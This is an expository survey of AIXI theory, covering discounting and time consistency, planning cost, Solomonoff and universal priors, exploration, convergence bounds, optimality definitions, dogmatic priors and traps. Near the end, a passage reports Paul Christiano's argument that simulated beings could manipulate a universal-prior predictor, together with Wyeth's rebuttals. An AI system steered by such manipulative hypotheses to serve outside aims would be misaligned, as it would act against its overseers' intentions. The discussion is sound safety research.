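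Hutter prefers weights such as γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), for which the effective horizon in cycle t is t, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. He compares this to people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favours an even slower decline, γ_t = 2^(−K(t)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function.

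The choice of weights affects which policy the agent follows, but often doesn't affect the long-run score. The main theorem in Hutter's 2006 paper is that, for weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the long-run average of a reward sequence equals its limiting discounted value whenever both exist.

### Plans that the agent later keeps

The agent with a window of two is short-sighted in the two-button game but carries out its plans, which it fails to do in some other environments. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can claim a single reward in any cycle. The reward is 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2, 3/4 in cycle 3 and so on, and the agent receives nothing while it waits. With a window of two, the agent in cycle 1 compares 1/2 now with 2/3 in the next cycle, so it waits. In cycle 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. The same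 happens in every later cycle, so the agent never claims the reward, although it always plans to claim it in the next cycle.

A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 does better. The discounted rewards in cycles 1 to 4 are 0.45, 0.54, 0.547 and 0.525, and they keep falling after that. The agent plans to claim the reward in cycle 3 and does so. An agent with a fixed lifetime also follows its plan, claiming the reward in its last cycle. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes an agent's changes of plan to bad planning, since the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

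Lattimore and Hutter identify exactly which weights avoid the problem. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent in cycle k gives to the reward of cycle t. The agent is time consistent if, in every environment, the weights of every cycle recommend the same policies for the future. This holds exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

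One direction of the proof is immediate, because multiplying all future weights by the same number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For the other direction, suppose the relative weight of two future cycles changes as the agent ages. Then some environment offers a choice between a reward in one cycle and a reward in the other, with the ratio of the rewards between the old and new break-even ratios. The younger agent plans to take one reward, but the older agent takes the other.

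A fixed lifetime passes this test because every reward up to cycle m keeps the weight 1. A window of two cycles fails it because the reward of cycle 3 has no weight in cycle 1, but in cycle 2 it has the same weight as the reward of cycle 2.

The theorem also yields a discrete version of a result Robert Strotz published in 1955. If weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting is consistent, because each extra cycle of delay must reduce the weight by the same factor. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people, gives a reward after n days a weight of 1/(1 + κn). With κ = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). Thirty days later, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people reverse their preference in this way.

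Weights that depend on the date of the reward are always consistent, because the reward of cycle t keeps the weight γ_t whatever the agent's age. An agent can therefore become more far-sighted without breaking its plans. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the best plan in the two-button game is to press S twice and then I. This plan's value in cycle 1 is about 0.442, compared with 0.35 for pressing I immediately and 0.4 for never pressing it. In cycle 3, the agent presses I as planned.

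Changing the factor γ itself can make the agent abandon its plan. An agent that uses γ = 0.5 in cycle 1 plans to press S forever, but if it switches to γ = 0.9 in cycle 2, it presses I. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies such agents and treats the choice of policy as a game, because the agent has a different objective in each cycle.

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) takes the same approach to an agent that knows its weights will change, comparing it to a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning to avoid temptation in the evening. Each cycle has its own player, who chooses one action and judges the outcome by that cycle's weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always an equilibrium, a policy from which no player gains by departing alone. In the example of the growing reward, a window of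 two gives exactly two equilibria, one that claims the reward in any odd cycle and earns 1/2, and one that claims it in any even cycle and earns 2/3. They see this ambiguity as another reason to choose consistent weights from the start.

Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the resulting loss, measured with the weights of cycle 1, by the sum of the changes in the weights over time. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off a discounted sum at a large enough depth. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious trouble seems rare in game-playing programs with a fixed search depth, presumably because few games reward endless waiting. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, tested the theory on a simulated agent that knew its environment, a simple Markov decision process.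 They reproduced several of the theoretical results for geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting, the last of which uses a negative power of time as the weight.

### The cost of exact planning

Expectimax examines a tree that branches on every possible action, then on every possible percept. If |A| is the number of actions and |E| the number of percepts, looking m cycles ahead takes time of order (|A| · |E|)^m. Veness and colleagues call this unacceptable for all but tiny values of m.

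The two-button game has two actions and five possible percepts, so a full tree for 20 cycles has 10^20 branches, of which about two million have nonzero probability. The calculation can be much smaller because only three situations matter: no light, green and red. It needs one value for each situation and each number of cycles left, which makes 60 values. This shortcut is not available in the general model, where every history is a separate state.

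*On the Computability of AIXI* collects the known results for narrower problems. For a Markov decision process, planning takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. With hidden states, deciding whether some policy exceeds a given value is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. This holds even when actions only reveal the hidden state and never change it. Without a limit on the horizon, planning with hidden states is undecidable in general.

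Discounting makes approximate planning possible in principle, because rewards far enough in the future can change the value by no more than any chosen ε. Leike and Hutter show that, for a computable μ, a program can find a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Exact planning is harder because two actions may have the same value, and a program that calculates both to more and more digits can never confirm that they are equal. Leike and Hutter therefore place exact AIμ only among the limit computable policies.

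## AIXI: planning under a universal prior over environments

AIXI replaces the known environment μ in AIμ's planner with a Bayesian mixture of environments. This requires a rule for setting the mixture's starting weights and a way for programs to respond to actions.

### A mixture that the planner can use

Take any finite or countable class of environments and give each environment ν a starting weight w(ν) above zero, so that the weights sum to 1. The mixture is

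ξ(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e_1:t || a_1:t), summed over the environments ν in the class.

The probability of the next percept is also a weighted average, using the current weights:

ξ(e_t | h_t a_t) = Σ w(ν | h_t) · ν(e_t | h_t a_t).

When the percept e_t arrives, Bayes' rule updates each weight:

w(ν | h_(t+1)) = w(ν | h_t) · ν(e_t | h_t a_t) / ξ(e_t | h_t a_t).

AIXI updates the weight of each environment based on the percept that follows an action, not on the action itself, because environments assign no probability to actions.

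The mixture ξ is itself an environment, so it can replace μ in AIμ's recursion without any other change. The resulting agent is AIξ. Each branch of its planning tree adds a percept to the history, and the probabilities further along the branch use the weights the agent would have after seeing that percept. AIξ therefore takes its own future learning into account when it plans.

For a fixed policy, the value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

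V^π_ξ(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V^π_ν(h).

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give a reason to choose by such averages. They consider an agent that accepts or rejects bets whose payoff depends on which program generates the data. They require, for example, that the agent accept any bet that cannot lose, and that two acceptable bets remain acceptable when combined. They prove that the agent must behave as if it had a weight for each program, accepting every bet whose weighted average payoff is positive and rejecting every one whose average is negative. The proof assumes that payoffs shrink towards zero along the list of programs.

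A Bayesian agent can also work without a model of its percepts. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a mixture environment, then introduces AIQI, an agent that uses a mixture to predict future total reward directly.

### Solomonoff's prior for sequences

AIξ works with any countable class and any positive weights. Solomonoff's theory supplies a specific choice for sequences that do not depend on actions. One form of its prior is M(x), the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs p whose output begins with x. The other is a sum over hypotheses:

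ξ_U(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over the lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with this prior. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* states that the two forms are equal up to a constant factor. Leike cites a proof by Wood and colleagues that M is a mixture of lower semicomputable semimeasures.

A particular kind of universal machine makes the connection easy to see. Suppose the machine reads a code for some other machine T, then passes all further input bits to T. If the code is 10 bits long, random input begins with it with probability 1/1024. After that, the output has the same distribution as T's output on random bits, which we can call λ_T. Adding up all the machines gives

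M(x) = Σ 2^(−c(T)) · λ_T(x),

where c(T) is the length of T's code. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure is λ_T for at least one machine T, so the sum over programs is also a mixture of all these hypotheses, and a shorter code means a larger weight. No code is the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights sum to at most 1.

Sunehag and Hutter explain the factor of one half per bit as indifference between the two values of the next bit. In their example, a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of the description separates vegetables from fruit and a second bit separates the two fruits, the carrot has probability 1/2 and each fruit has 1/4. If each item instead has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet, each has probability 1/3. Indifference therefore gives definite probabilities only once someone has chosen how to describe the possibilities, which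 for AIXI means choosing a universal machine.

### Programs that receive the actions

Hutter's extension gives the actions to the program as input. Let U be a universal chronological machine, which reads the actions only up to a_t before it prints e_t. Write U(q, a_1:t) = e_1:t if U, running program q, returns the percepts e_1:t for the actions a_1:t. With ℓ(q) for the length of q in bits, the universal mixture is

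ξ(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over the programs q with U(q, a_1:t) = e_1:t.

As before, the universal prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. AIXI is AIξ with this mixture as ξ.

The length of q does not include a description of the agent's actions, which q receives as input, so a simple environment keeps a high weight even when the agent's behaviour is complicated. Suppose the environment repeats each bit the agent outputs, and the agent chooses 1,000 bits by tossing a coin. If a program that copies its input takes 20 bits, it contributes 2^(−20) to ξ whatever the agent does. If the program had to print the actions as well, it would almost certainly need about 1,000 more bits to specify them, and its weight would be around 2^(−1020).

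Each q is deterministic, but the mixture also covers stochastic environments, which Hutter treats as mixtures of deterministic ones. For the noisy line, a program can consist of a fixed part of c bits followed by bits that determine when the errors occur. The programs that produce a particular pattern of k errors in t cycles then have a total weight of 2^(−c) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(t−k), which is the weight of the fixed part multiplied by the probability of that pattern.

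Because each percept includes a reward, every program in the sum also contains a rule for generating rewards. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI starts out uncertain about the reward function as well as the rest of the environment, and gives simpler reward functions more weight. It has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives.

### The AIXI equation

With a fixed lifetime of m cycles, AIXI's action in cycle t is

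a_t = arg max Σ max Σ ... max Σ [r_t + ... + r_m] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The maxima over a_t, ..., a_m alternate, in order of time, with the sums over e_t, ..., e_m before the bracket. The last sum is over the programs q with U(q, a_1:m) = e_1:m.

1. q is a program that could be the environment, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its starting weight. Each extra bit of length halves it.
2. U(q, a_1:m) = e_1:m is the test a program must pass to count. The first t − 1 actions and percepts are the actual history, and the rest are one possible future. The program must reproduce every percept so far and then continue with the percepts of that future.
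3. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that pass. The result is ξ(e_1:m || a_1:m).
4. The bracket is the reward that AIXI would collect in that future. It leaves out the rewards before cycle t because no action can change them now.
5. The outer sums average over percepts, and the maxima choose the best action after each percept. This is the expectimax calculation of AIμ.
6. "Arg max" stands for the action at which the first maximum occurs. AIXI takes this action, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation with the longer history.

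AIXI learns through the test in part 2, which excludes a program from all later calculations once its output differs from a percept. The surviving programs keep their original weights, but their shares of the total rise because the total has fallen. Dividing each weight by the total weight of the programs that fit the history so far would turn the weights into probabilities. The equation omits this division because it would scale the value of every action equally.

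*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that the sum can use 2^(−ℓ(q)) rather than 2^(−K(q)), even though a badly written program can be long when the environment it describes is simple. Every long program has an equivalent program close to the shortest possible length, and that program is also in the sum.

Hutter points out that the action and percept sets, the machine U and the lifetime m completely determine AIXI's behaviour. If the agent discounts future rewards instead of having a fixed lifetime, a discounted sum of rewards replaces the sum in brackets.

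### How planning produces exploration

In the two-button game, pressing S always gives a reward of 0.4. The first press of I only turns on a light, and later presses give a reward of 1 if the light is green and 0 if it is red. AIμ was given the probability of each colour, which was 1/2. Suppose instead that the agent is in one of two worlds, one where the light is always green and one where it is always red, but does not know which.

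Suppose the green world takes a 3-bit program and the red world a 5-bit program. If we ignore all other programs, the weights of these two programs, 1/8 and 1/32, rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. With two cycles left, the three best plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Reward in the green world | Reward in the red world | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, then S | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| I, then I whatever the colour | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
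| I, then I after green or S after red | 1 | 0.4 | 0.88 |

AIXI presses I. The original weights give the same ranking, with 0.1375 for the best plan and 0.125 for the other two.

The option of switching to S after a red light adds 0.4 in a world with weight 0.2, which accounts for the extra 0.08. AIXI explores when the reward it expects to gain by acting on new information exceeds the reward it expects to give up to get that information, so it doesn't need the occasional random actions that many learning algorithms use to explore.

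The benefit does not depend on expecting the green world to gain weight. Before the first press of I, the expected weight of the green world after the press is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8, the same as its current weight. Leike shows that in any Bayesian mixture, the expected future weight of a hypothesis, calculated with the mixture's own probabilities, equals its present weight.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares AIXI to the traditional Bayesian solution of the bandit problem. That solution starts from a prior over each slot machine's unknown chance of paying out and chooses the pulls that maximise total expected reward. Like AIXI, the exact method, known as Gittins indices, balances immediate reward against information without a separate rule for exploring. AIXI extends the approach from slot machines to every computable environment.

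### How exploration can stop

The calculation that makes AIXI explore can also lead it to stop exploring or never start. If the two program lengths are swapped, the green world has weight 0.2 and the red world 0.8. With two cycles left, pressing I and then responding to the light is worth 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.52, while pressing S twice is worth 0.8. With n cycles left, the two values are 0.52 · (n − 1) and 0.4 · n, so AIXI presses I first only if at least five cycles remain.

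With geometric discounting, pressing I immediately has value 0.52γ, and pressing S forever has value 0.4. An agent with γ = 0.7 therefore presses S. The reward of 0.4 is the same in both worlds, so the weights don't change, and the agent faces the same choice in every cycle and presses S forever. If the green world is real, pressing I from the start would have had value 0.7.

Bad luck can also end exploration after it has begun. Suppose there is no light, and each press of I gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in a good world and 0.1 in a bad one. S still gives 0.4, both worlds have weight 0.5, and γ is 0.5. The agent tries I, since its expected reward is 0.5. In the good world, this press gives no reward with probability 0.1. If that happens, the weight of the good world falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the expected reward of I falls to 0.18. The agent looks ahead only a few cycles, so the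 chance of discovering that it is in the good world does not justify another try. It presses S from then on and receives no further evidence about I.

### How many errors AIXI makes

What AIXI can learn depends on the grain-of-truth condition, w(μ) > 0, which requires the agent's prior to give the true environment some weight. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the term goes back to work by Kalai and Lehrer in 1993. AIXI satisfies the condition whenever μ is computable, because its class includes every computable environment. The mixture then dominates μ for every sequence of actions:

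ξ(e_1:t || a_1:t) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e_1:t || a_1:t).

The weight that ξ gives to the true environment μ limits how often AIXI can assign a low probability to the percept it then receives. Suppose μ is deterministic and has a 100-bit program, so that its weight is at least 2^(−100). Since μ gives the actual percepts probability 1, ξ must give the entire sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100), however long it becomes. That probability is the product of the probabilities ξ gave to each percept in turn. At most 100 of these can be 1/2 or less, because any more would push the product below 2^(−100).

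For environments with chance, the theory compares the two sets of probabilities using the expected value, under μ, of

ln [ μ(e_t | h_t a_t) / ξ(e_t | h_t a_t) ].

This is zero if the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. Added over the first n cycles, the logarithms combine into the logarithm of μ(e_1:n || a_1:n) / ξ(e_1:n || a_1:n), which can never exceed ln(1/w(μ)) because ξ dominates μ. When the percept is a single bit, the expected logarithm in each cycle is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to a 1. Hence

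Σ E[(ξ(1 | h_t a_t) − μ(1 | h_t a_t))²] ≤ ½ · ln(1/w(μ)), summed over all cycles t.

With w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), the bound is about 0.35 · K(μ), or 35 for an environment of complexity 100. Because the bound applies to a sum over infinitely many cycles, the squared errors must shrink to zero. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* derives the bound for sequences and notes that the same proof works with actions, which are "pure spectators" in it. The bound holds however the agent chooses its actions, as long as the errors counted are those for the percepts that follow.

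Any positive weights give a finite bound, but its size depends on w(μ). *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* mentions the alternative of listing the hypotheses in some order and giving the i-th one weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The agent would still converge, but the environments it learned quickly would be those early in the list, which need not be the simple ones.

The argument can also start from any later history h_t. The expected squared errors from then on add up to at most ½ · ln(1/w(μ | h_t)), so the bound shrinks as μ gains weight. This smaller bound matters because AIXI begins with no knowledge of our world. Hutter imagines it controlling a humanoid robot, which would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch and would run out of battery without a teacher. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues that early percepts can carry information about μ in any form, and that initially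 enormous bounds may become small once the agent has received this information.

### Convergence over the whole future

A planner adds up rewards over many cycles, so it may need more than accurate predictions of the next percept. Leike distinguishes predicting (forecasting the next symbol well) from merging (arriving at accurate beliefs about the entire future).

Laplace's rule gives forecasts of the next coin toss that converge to the true probability, but its forecasts of long-run events may not. After k heads in n tosses, the rule gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin lands heads with probability 0.3, this forecast converges to 0.3. But the rule is equivalent to a uniform prior over all possible biases, which gives probability zero to any exact value. After any number of tosses, the rule therefore still gives probability zero to the event that the long-run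 share of heads is exactly 0.3, although the true probability of that event is 1.

A mixture with a grain of truth does merge with the true environment. To measure this, take a policy π and let μ^π and ξ^π be the distributions over histories that it produces in μ and ξ. After history h, their distance over the next k cycles is

D_k = ½ · Σ |ξ^π(h' | h) − μ^π(h' | h)|, summed over all continuations h' of k cycles.

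This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event in those cycles. It never decreases as k grows, and its limit D_∞ covers the whole future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the relevant theorem in 1962. In the form that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives, if ξ^π dominates μ^π, then with probability 1 under μ^π,

D_∞(ξ^π, μ^π | h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

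The theorem holds even if the environment changes its rules over time or contains other agents that learn, provided the prior gives the environment positive weight.

AIXI therefore learns the value of its own policy, meaning that in the long run it can accurately predict how much reward it will receive if it keeps following that policy. Normalised discounted rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy's values under ξ and μ differ by at most D_∞.

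The theorem still holds if the requirement of positive weight is weakened to absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero under ξ^π also has probability zero under μ^π. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* calls absolute continuity the grain-of-truth property and positive weight the strong grain-of-truth property.

Leike gives an example of a predictor that learns to predict a source correctly without dominating it. The source prints 1 with probability 2/3 until its first 0, then behaves like a fair coin. A predictor that assumes a fair coin throughout gives t ones in a row a probability (3/4)^t times the true one. This ratio approaches zero as t grows, so the predictor does not dominate the source. But the first 0 arrives with probability 1, and from then on the predictor's probabilities are exactly right.

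### Actions that AIXI never takes

The error bound and the convergence theorem apply only to the percepts that follow the actions AIXI takes, not to those that would have followed the actions it rejects. The theorem compares ξ and μ under the same policy π, so it can hold even if they differ in ways that following π never reveals.

The predictions of ξ can converge to those of μ even if the weight of μ never approaches 1. For example, the agent that presses S forever receives 0.4 in every cycle in both the green and red worlds, so D_∞ is zero from the start and the theorem holds trivially. If the real world is green, the agent still gives the red world a weight of 0.8 after a million cycles.

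For AIXI's choices to approach those of AIμ, it must also correctly predict the results of actions it doesn't take. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls an environment uniform if the prediction error for every alternative action is at most a constant times the error for the action taken. In a uniform environment with a bounded horizon, the proportion of AIXI's decisions that are wrong, weighted by the reward they lose, goes to zero. According to the paper, some relevant environments are not uniform. The two-button game is an example when the agent never presses I. Its error for S is zero, but its error for I is 0.8, because it gives the green light a probability of 0.2 when the true probability is 1. The error for I is therefore larger than any constant times the error for S.

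The difficulty does not arise in pure sequence prediction, where each new symbol reveals what every possible guess would have earned. Solomonoff's predictor therefore comes with a guarantee about its decisions as well as its probabilities. If each guess costs between 0 and 1, and L is the expected total loss of a predictor that knows μ, then the expected total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds L by at most

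2 · ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 · √(L · ln 2 · K(μ)).

Since L cannot exceed the number of guesses n, the extra loss per guess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. An agent with two buttons sees only the result of the button it presses.

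## What AIXI is and is not guaranteed to achieve

AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so accurate predictions do not ensure good decisions. Theorists have therefore had to define separately what it means for a learning agent to act optimally. They cannot require it to match AIμ in every environment, because the same first action may be safe in one and fatal in another. Every workable definition therefore requires less, and some require almost nothing.

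### Optimal on average

A policy is Bayes-optimal for a mixture ξ if no other policy has a higher value in ξ. Hutter defined AIXI to be Bayes-optimal for the universal mixture, so this property needs no proof. How meaningful it is depends on the weights in the mixture.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same average to define a measure of intelligence, which they took to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy π is

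Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V^π_ν, summed over all environments ν in the class,

where V^π_ν is the policy's value before the first cycle and w(ν) is the universal prior, for example 2^(−K(ν)). AIXI has the highest possible score, again by definition.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the score always lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains one environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. It also shows that a very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. A third result is that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A program could store AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards, and if k is large enough, discounting makes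 the later rewards negligible. Such a table exists for every k, although there is no general method for filling it in.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Leike and Hutter later showed that every other policy has it too, including one that always takes the same action.

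To see why, suppose that a policy π' beats π in some environment and does at least as well in all the others. The two policies must choose different actions after some history h that both can reach. Consider an environment that returns the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one π would take and reward 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π gets more reward than π', which contradicts the assumption.

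A short program can describe this environment, because it only has to contain the history h and one action. The environment is therefore in the class even if π is not computable. Leike and Hutter add that the environment needs only finitely many hidden states, so Pareto optimality is equally uninformative in some much smaller classes.

### Classes in which a Bayesian agent must succeed

A Bayesian agent can have a guarantee in narrower classes of environments. Suppose the histories come from some fixed policy, which need not be the agent's own. A policy is self-optimising for a class if, in every environment ν of the class, its value approaches the best possible value V*_ν as these histories grow longer. *A Model-Free Universal AI* restates another of Hutter's results from 2002: if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too.

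The idea behind the result is short. Call V*_ν(h) − V^π_ν(h) the gap of policy π in ν. The average gap over the class is

Σ w(ν | h) · [V*_ν(h) − V^π_ν(h)] = Σ w(ν | h) · V*_ν(h) − V^π_ξ(h).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the largest V^π_ξ, so it has the smallest average gap. If another policy's average gap shrinks to zero, the Bayes-optimal policy's does too. Since no gap can be negative and the weight of the true environment does not fall to zero, the gap in the true environment also shrinks to zero.

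According to Leike and Hutter, the guarantee covers Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, provided its effective horizon grows without limit. The growing horizon is essential because an agent with the fixed discount γ = 0.5 can abandon the better of two slot machines after one unlucky try.

The universal class has no self-optimising policy. In the game with a green or red light, a policy that always presses S produces the same histories in both worlds. After such a history, a far-sighted agent should press I in the green world and S in the red one. No policy can do both, so Hutter's theorem gives AIXI no guarantee for the universal class.

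### Success in the long run

A more promising definition ignores early mistakes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Lattimore and Hutter, introduced it in two versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ of the class,

V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, on the histories that the policy itself produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first t cycles goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making bad mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

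A family of worlds with two buttons, S and I, shows how the versions differ. Button S always gives a reward of 0.5. In the dull world, button I always gives 0. In world n, for each positive whole number n, button I gives 0 through cycle n and 1 in every later cycle. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

No deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all these worlds. A policy that presses I infinitely often in the dull world has a value of at most 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 at each of those presses, compared with 0.5 for always pressing S, so the gap does not converge to zero. A policy that stops pressing I in the dull world after some cycle n behaves the same way in world n, where it sees the same percepts, so it earns 0.5 forever while the best policy earns 1. For the class of all computable environments, Lattimore and Hutter proved that every deterministic policy has an environment where its gap exceeds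 any given number below 1/4 infinitely often.

An agent can achieve weak optimality in this example by pressing I in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until doing so brings a reward, and in every cycle after that. It will find the reward in every world n, and in the dull world its tests become so rare that the average reward lost per cycle tends to zero.

### How AIXI misses the reward

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. A Bayesian agent that considers only the worlds above can fail in the same way. For example, the agent could start with a weight of 1/2 on the dull world and 1/(2n(n + 1)) on each world n, so that the weights add up to 1.

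Suppose the agent presses I in cycle s and gets nothing. This rules out worlds 1 to s − 1, and the remaining worlds in which I will ever pay then have a combined weight of 1/(s + 1). Another press of I has a value of at most 1 in those worlds and at most 0.45 in the dull world, so its value in the mixture is at most

1/(s + 1) · 1 + s/(s + 1) · 0.45.

For s = 10 this is exactly 0.5, and for larger s it is less. Even the figure for s = 10 is too high, because it assumes that I already gives a reward in every world where it ever will. After a failed test in cycle 10 or later, the agent therefore prefers S. Pressing S gives a reward of 0.5 in every world, so the weights no longer change and the agent never presses I again. If the agent is in a world n where I starts giving rewards only after the last test, it earns half of what it could from then on, and its average gap approaches 0.5.

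Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. Because early rewards count most, the agent has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows much, so it relies on its prior. Without further exploration, it keeps any biases in the prior.

### A prior that forbids exploration

How much AIXI explores depends on its prior, and a universal prior can reduce exploration almost to nothing. Leike and Hutter construct such a prior, which they call a dogmatic prior.

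1. Choose any computable deterministic policy π, a universal mixture ξ and a small number ε above zero.
2. Define an environment ν that gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays 0 forever.
3. Form the new mixture ξ' = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ. It still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is also a universal mixture.

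ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so no percept can change their relative weights. These stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, or about 0.91 and 0.09 when ε = 0.1.

Any departure from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in the new mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is below ε. Following π has the same value as it had in ξ. As long as that value exceeds ε, the agent's best action is the one π prescribes. With ε = 0.1, the agent follows π unless the value of doing so falls to 0.1 or below, however much better another policy would do.

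The policy π can be very poor. In Leike and Hutter's bit-prediction example, π predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does the same, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead would avoid this, because it ignores any penalty in later cycles.

The Legg-Hutter score changes with the prior in the same way. An AIXI that uses a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value when measured with the original mixture ξ. Changing the measure instead can give the original AIXI a low score. If the measure gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where the reward is 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI takes and 1 forever otherwise, AIXI scores at most ε, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. For a suitable universal prior, a policy of doing nothing scores close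 to the maximum.

If the agent has a fixed lifetime of m cycles, a universal machine can even make all policies equally good. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the machine uses the first m bits of each program to decide when to swap them. If bit t is 1, it swaps the two actions in cycle t. The rest of the program runs as usual. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so both actions are equally likely to have any given effect. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

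### Why Solomonoff's predictor survives a bad machine

A predictor based on a strange universal machine makes more errors at first but recovers from them. If an interpreter of c bits lets machine U' run the programs of machine U, then

M_U'(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M_U(x) for every string x.

The bound on the predictor's total error therefore rises by at most an amount proportional to c. The predictor sees each symbol regardless of what it guessed, so evidence against a bad hypothesis keeps arriving and eventually outweighs the bias. AIXI has to act to get such evidence, and the bias can prevent it from taking the action it needs.

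One possible rule is to allow only machines that can imitate each other with short interpreters. This would exclude the machine that swaps actions, since each of its programs is longer than the agent's lifetime, but the dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. Leike and Hutter calculate that it can imitate the original machine with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is only 7 bits for ε = 0.01. An interpreter in the other direction has to contain a description of π, which can also be short. Any such rule also needs a reference machine to begin with, so the question of which machine to choose remains. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

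Cole Wyeth considers this dependence natural. A concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so choosing a machine means giving the agent some knowledge, and no prior represents pure ignorance. He thinks it is sensible for an agent not to explore when it expects a bad result. He adds that people can correct the agent's false beliefs by supplying a suitable history of actions and percepts, because AIXI learns from whatever history it receives. With the dogmatic prior, one recorded departure from π that led to a positive reward would reduce the weight of ν to zero.

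This answers the objection that AIXI is simply broken, but it requires a teacher who knows which beliefs need correcting. It also does not restore the Legg-Hutter score as a measure everyone must accept. Genewein and colleagues likewise grant that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest that training on as much varied data as possible may remedy this.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that even an ordinary universal prior may favour manipulative hypotheses. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program could simulate a whole universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior, and arrange for their own universe to output a copy of such a predictor's data followed by a continuation that serves their aims. Wyeth objects that nobody has proved any of this. Such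 a hypothesis must fit all past data, so the predictor would have to assign a significant probability to being in a simulation. He expects the simulators and their moment of interference to need a longer description than plain physics, though no one has written the programs needed to compare their lengths. The hypothesis also loses weight with every cycle that passes without interference. One reader replied that the simulators could run a huge number of copies and keep restarting them from an undisturbed state, which would stop their combined weight from falling.

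### Traps

Dogmatic priors work because some environments contain traps, bad situations that no sequence of actions can undo, and an agent cannot rule them out in advance. If one of two first actions is fatal and the agent does not know which, choosing at random gives it a one in two chance of picking the fatal one. Its expected regret, or forgone reward, then grows in proportion to time. Leike concludes that no agent can keep regret growing more slowly than this in general environments.

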